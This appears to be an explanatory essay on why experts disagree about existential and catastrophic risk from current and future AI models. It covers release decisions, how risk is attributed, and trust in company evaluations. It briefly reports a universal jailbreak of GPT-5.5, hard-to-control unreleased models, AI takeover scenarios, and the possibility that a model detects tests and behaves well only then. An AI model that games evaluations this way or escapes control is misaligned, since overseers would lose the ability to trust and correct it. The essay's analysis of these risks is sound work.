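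Christiano also thinks AI progress could become even faster. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he told his Toronto audience that AI had brought more progress in mathematics in October 2026 than the previous decade had, and asked what would happen if machine learning research went the same way. Machine learning is messier and needs more computing power, but companies are investing heavily in automating it. Christiano thinks that if they succeed completely, six months could bring more progress in methods than the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

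This helps explain why Christiano and the median sceptic disagree about the coming decade. It explains little of the disagreement about existing models, because a leap in the next model's ability doesn't make Astra more capable. It also doesn't explain why Hubinger and Coxon disagree, since both fear a rapid rise to superintelligence.

Tallinn raised a possibility between these extremes. Before a superintelligence exists, he said, there might be an AI that is barely able to survive without people or do massive damage, and that might try. Such an AI might fail and give everyone a warning. Someone who finds this likely could reasonably assign a higher probability to a lesser catastrophe from the next few models and a lower one to extinction.

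### Whether a model is to blame for its successor

Present models probably contribute more to Hubinger's 10% estimate than his description of them as low-risk suggests. He fears self-improvement, and METR found that present models are already helping Anthropic's models improve almost twice as fast.

Suppose the chance of extinction within a decade is 10%, but would be 9% if researchers had none of the current models, because they would have more time to work on safety. Together, current models would then add one percentage point of risk, a hundred times what Miller would accept from each new GPT. But Astra alone could add almost no risk, because researchers without it would use Claude or Gemini instead. So Hubinger could be right to call every current model low-risk, and a campaigner could also be right to call the class unacceptable.

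The numbers are invented, and current models could even lower the total risk. They help with safety research, and they might speed that up more than they speed up the arrival of superintelligence.

### Trust in the companies' tests

Hubinger cited Anthropic's own Risk Report when he called the risk low, so his reassurance is less convincing to anyone who doubts that the company can judge itself. Shakeel Hashim expressed such doubts about OpenAI in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Experts at the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version. Hashim concluded that GPT-5.5 might or might not be totally safe to release, and that OpenAI should not be the one to decide.

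Someone who thinks GPT-5.5 is almost certainly harmless could share this objection, because it is about how companies decide. But distrust can also raise a person's estimate of the risk. In the earlier GPT-5 example, someone who doubted METR's checks ended up with an estimate about ten times as high.

Christiano complained that companies keep the most important evidence about acceleration private, and he wants the world to judge every developer by behaviour that outsiders can verify. One critic of his decision to join the board trusts the companies even less. The critic argued that AI companies had captured the field of AI safety, and saw the appointment as a commitment not to speak honestly about them.

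### Danger inside the company and danger after release

Another reader of Christiano's statement thought that most of the extinction risk comes from training a model and running it internally. On this view, a committee that can only delay releases would act too late. Coxon also focused on training when he asked his fellow researchers whether they wanted to start training a superintelligence without a rigorous understanding of its mind. The Hugging Face breach, which came from an internal test, and the Axios report of unreleased models that are hard to control also suggest that models can pose risks before release.

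Someone who is mainly afraid of misuse should worry more about Astra's release than its training, because few people can misuse a model that only its developer can run. Two people can therefore both object to Astra, while one wants a halt to training and the other wants tighter limits on customers.

Christiano now has some influence over both. He sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. According to an agreement with California's attorney general, the committee can require safety measures and halt a release even if the company's own thresholds would permit it. People discussing his appointment disagreed about whether OpenAI would obey the committee on important decisions.

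Tallinn sees a third effect of release decisions, on the race between companies. He welcomed Anthropic's choice to hold back Claude Mythos Preview, partly because restraint by one company might relieve the pressure on the others. Yet despite how worried he is about AI, he called OpenClaw, a publicly available AI agent, a net positive at that point. He said most of the risks would exist without it, but people wouldn't see them. He made these comments four months before Astra came out, so we can't infer his view of that release from them.

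### Different disasters get different odds

Hubinger estimates the chance that every human dies, while Christiano estimates the chance of a loss of control that many people might survive. If 40% of AI takeovers killed everyone, Christiano's 15% over three years would amount to a 6% chance of extinction, so his view may be closer to Hubinger's than it first appears. Axios reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes short of extinction. Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of extinction at 10 to 20% and says that anyone who offers such numbers is just reporting a gut feeling.

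The adversarial collaboration defined existential catastrophe especially narrowly, as a disaster that kills everyone or causes a collapse lasting at least a million years. AI could take permanent control of a world with billions of people in it without meeting that definition. For this reason, one concerned participant lowered their forecast of existential catastrophe even though they had come to think a takeover was more likely.

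Some of the disagreement also comes from how AGI is defined. In a 2026 online discussion, one writer cited public forecasts giving a 10% chance of AGI within the year and called for an immediate global pause. A critic replied that some of the forecasts defined AGI by a short list of tasks, such as answering exam questions, playing an old video game and passing for human in conversation. The critic argued that a system could do all of these and pose no danger to anyone.

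People can reach opposite conclusions about the risk from current models because they are considering different outcomes. PauseAI can be right that current models are not an existential threat even if an attacker using Astra could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Someone who protects power grids may consider Astra the most dangerous model yet, while someone who studies AI takeover considers it fairly safe.

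### What people gain from what they say

A public statement about risk may also be intended to influence people. Tallinn explained that the Future of Life Institute chose six months for its 2023 pause letter after an internal debate, partly to make it obvious that no pause could happen without governments. The six months were therefore not an estimate of how long it would take to make GPT-5 safe.

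Financial interests also complicate the disagreement. Some people read Hubinger's post as fear marketing by Anthropic, which was weeks away from selling shares to the public. According to Infobae, the technology site Gizmodo observed that some AI safety groups raise funds and that urgency helps them, but thought it cynical to treat that as the whole explanation. Tallinn said that company heads who admit the danger find it easier to hire talented people, many of whom take it seriously themselves. He also thought that some people dismiss the risk because their income or public image depends on doing so.

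These motives could bias people toward either view, so they are a poor guide to who is right. Hubinger's claim that present models are low-risk suits a company that sells them, but his 10% estimate hardly does. Checking whether someone's view changed with their interests is more useful. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he left. Long before Christiano joined OpenAI's board, Fortune (2023) reported that he put the chance of an AI takeover that kills many or most people at 10 to 20%. If anything, some readers thought his new role had made him soften his language.

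People also influence each other. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Tallinn says he mostly defers to *AI 2027* and to others who study timelines, so his agreement adds little evidence beyond theirs.

### The case against extinction

The sceptics in the collaboration thought AI could do harm, and one said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". But they doubted a series of claims that must all be true for AI to kill everyone this century. AI must become far more capable than people in every important area, including physical work, where some thought a long tail of tasks would still need humans. It must also develop goals that lead to human extinction and be able to kill people in the most remote places, and society must fail to stop it in time.

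As with the four factors earlier, small disagreements multiply. If all four claims are equally likely, each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, the two final medians correspond to

0.67^4 ≈ 20%

0.186^4 ≈ 0.12%

so the groups would differ by a factor of only about 3.6 on each claim. This is a good reason to be suspicious of a confident 20%, but also of a confident 0.12%. There may be several ways for each claim to come true, and people who list the steps of an argument often forget the alternatives.

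Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, says that any estimate of the probability of doom is a wild guess and that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that most AI runs on, sees safety as an engineering problem that he expects the laboratories to solve, according to a summary by his critic Zvi in *AI #188*. If they couldn't, Huang would want strict safety rules, because he is used to products that have to work every time. The analogy with chips is weaker for a model that can detect when it is being tested and behave well for that reason, since a chip can't do that.

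A more extreme sceptic in the online discussion about AGI put the chance that anyone creates it by the end of 2035 far below one in 10,000. They argued that forecasts like *AI 2027* turn guesses into precise-looking dates, and that current methods may never lead to AGI. The complaint about guesses is fair, but a flaw in someone else's model isn't enough to support such a tiny probability, which looks much harder to defend after AI's progress in mathematics and research in 2026.

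White House advisers made a different argument after GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025. Lovely reports in *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo* that David Sacks said the doomsayers' predictions had been wrong, and that Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI harmful and effectively disproved. The disappointment was evidence against the expectation that GPT-5 would be a huge step towards AGI, but it had no bearing on the views of people like Hubinger, who fear later systems.

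### The same test results and a different verdict

Suppose three people accept every test result for Astra and agree that it has a 0.01% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by its own actions. They also agree that nine tenths of this risk would exist without Astra, because a rival model would do the same harm, and that Astra adds a further 0.1% risk by bringing more dangerous successors closer. All three would refuse a model with a risk above 0.05%.

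| What the person counts | Risk from Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Only direct harm that a rival would not have caused | 0.001% | Accept |
| All direct harm | 0.01% | Accept |
| All direct harm, plus the earlier arrival of successors | 0.11% | Refuse |

The figures are invented. All three people in the example agree on what Astra can do, so further tests of its abilities would not settle their disagreement. Even if they also agreed on what to count, they could still reach different verdicts if their limits were as far apart as Miller's and Russell's.

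People also use models without approving of the effort that produced them. Zvi uses Claude Opus 5.5 for most of his work and has tried an agent based on Astra. His review of GPT-6.2 Astra in *AI #197* complained mainly that it had become less useful in many ways. In the same post, he wrote that it would be "kind of insane" to keep trying to build a superintelligence without a good plan for what happens afterwards.

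Hubinger and Coxon, who both worked at Anthropic, are the closest real example of this disagreement. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct about the danger, and neither based his argument on a disputed test result. Coxon concluded that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly and left, while Hubinger believed it was trying its best, even though it did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.
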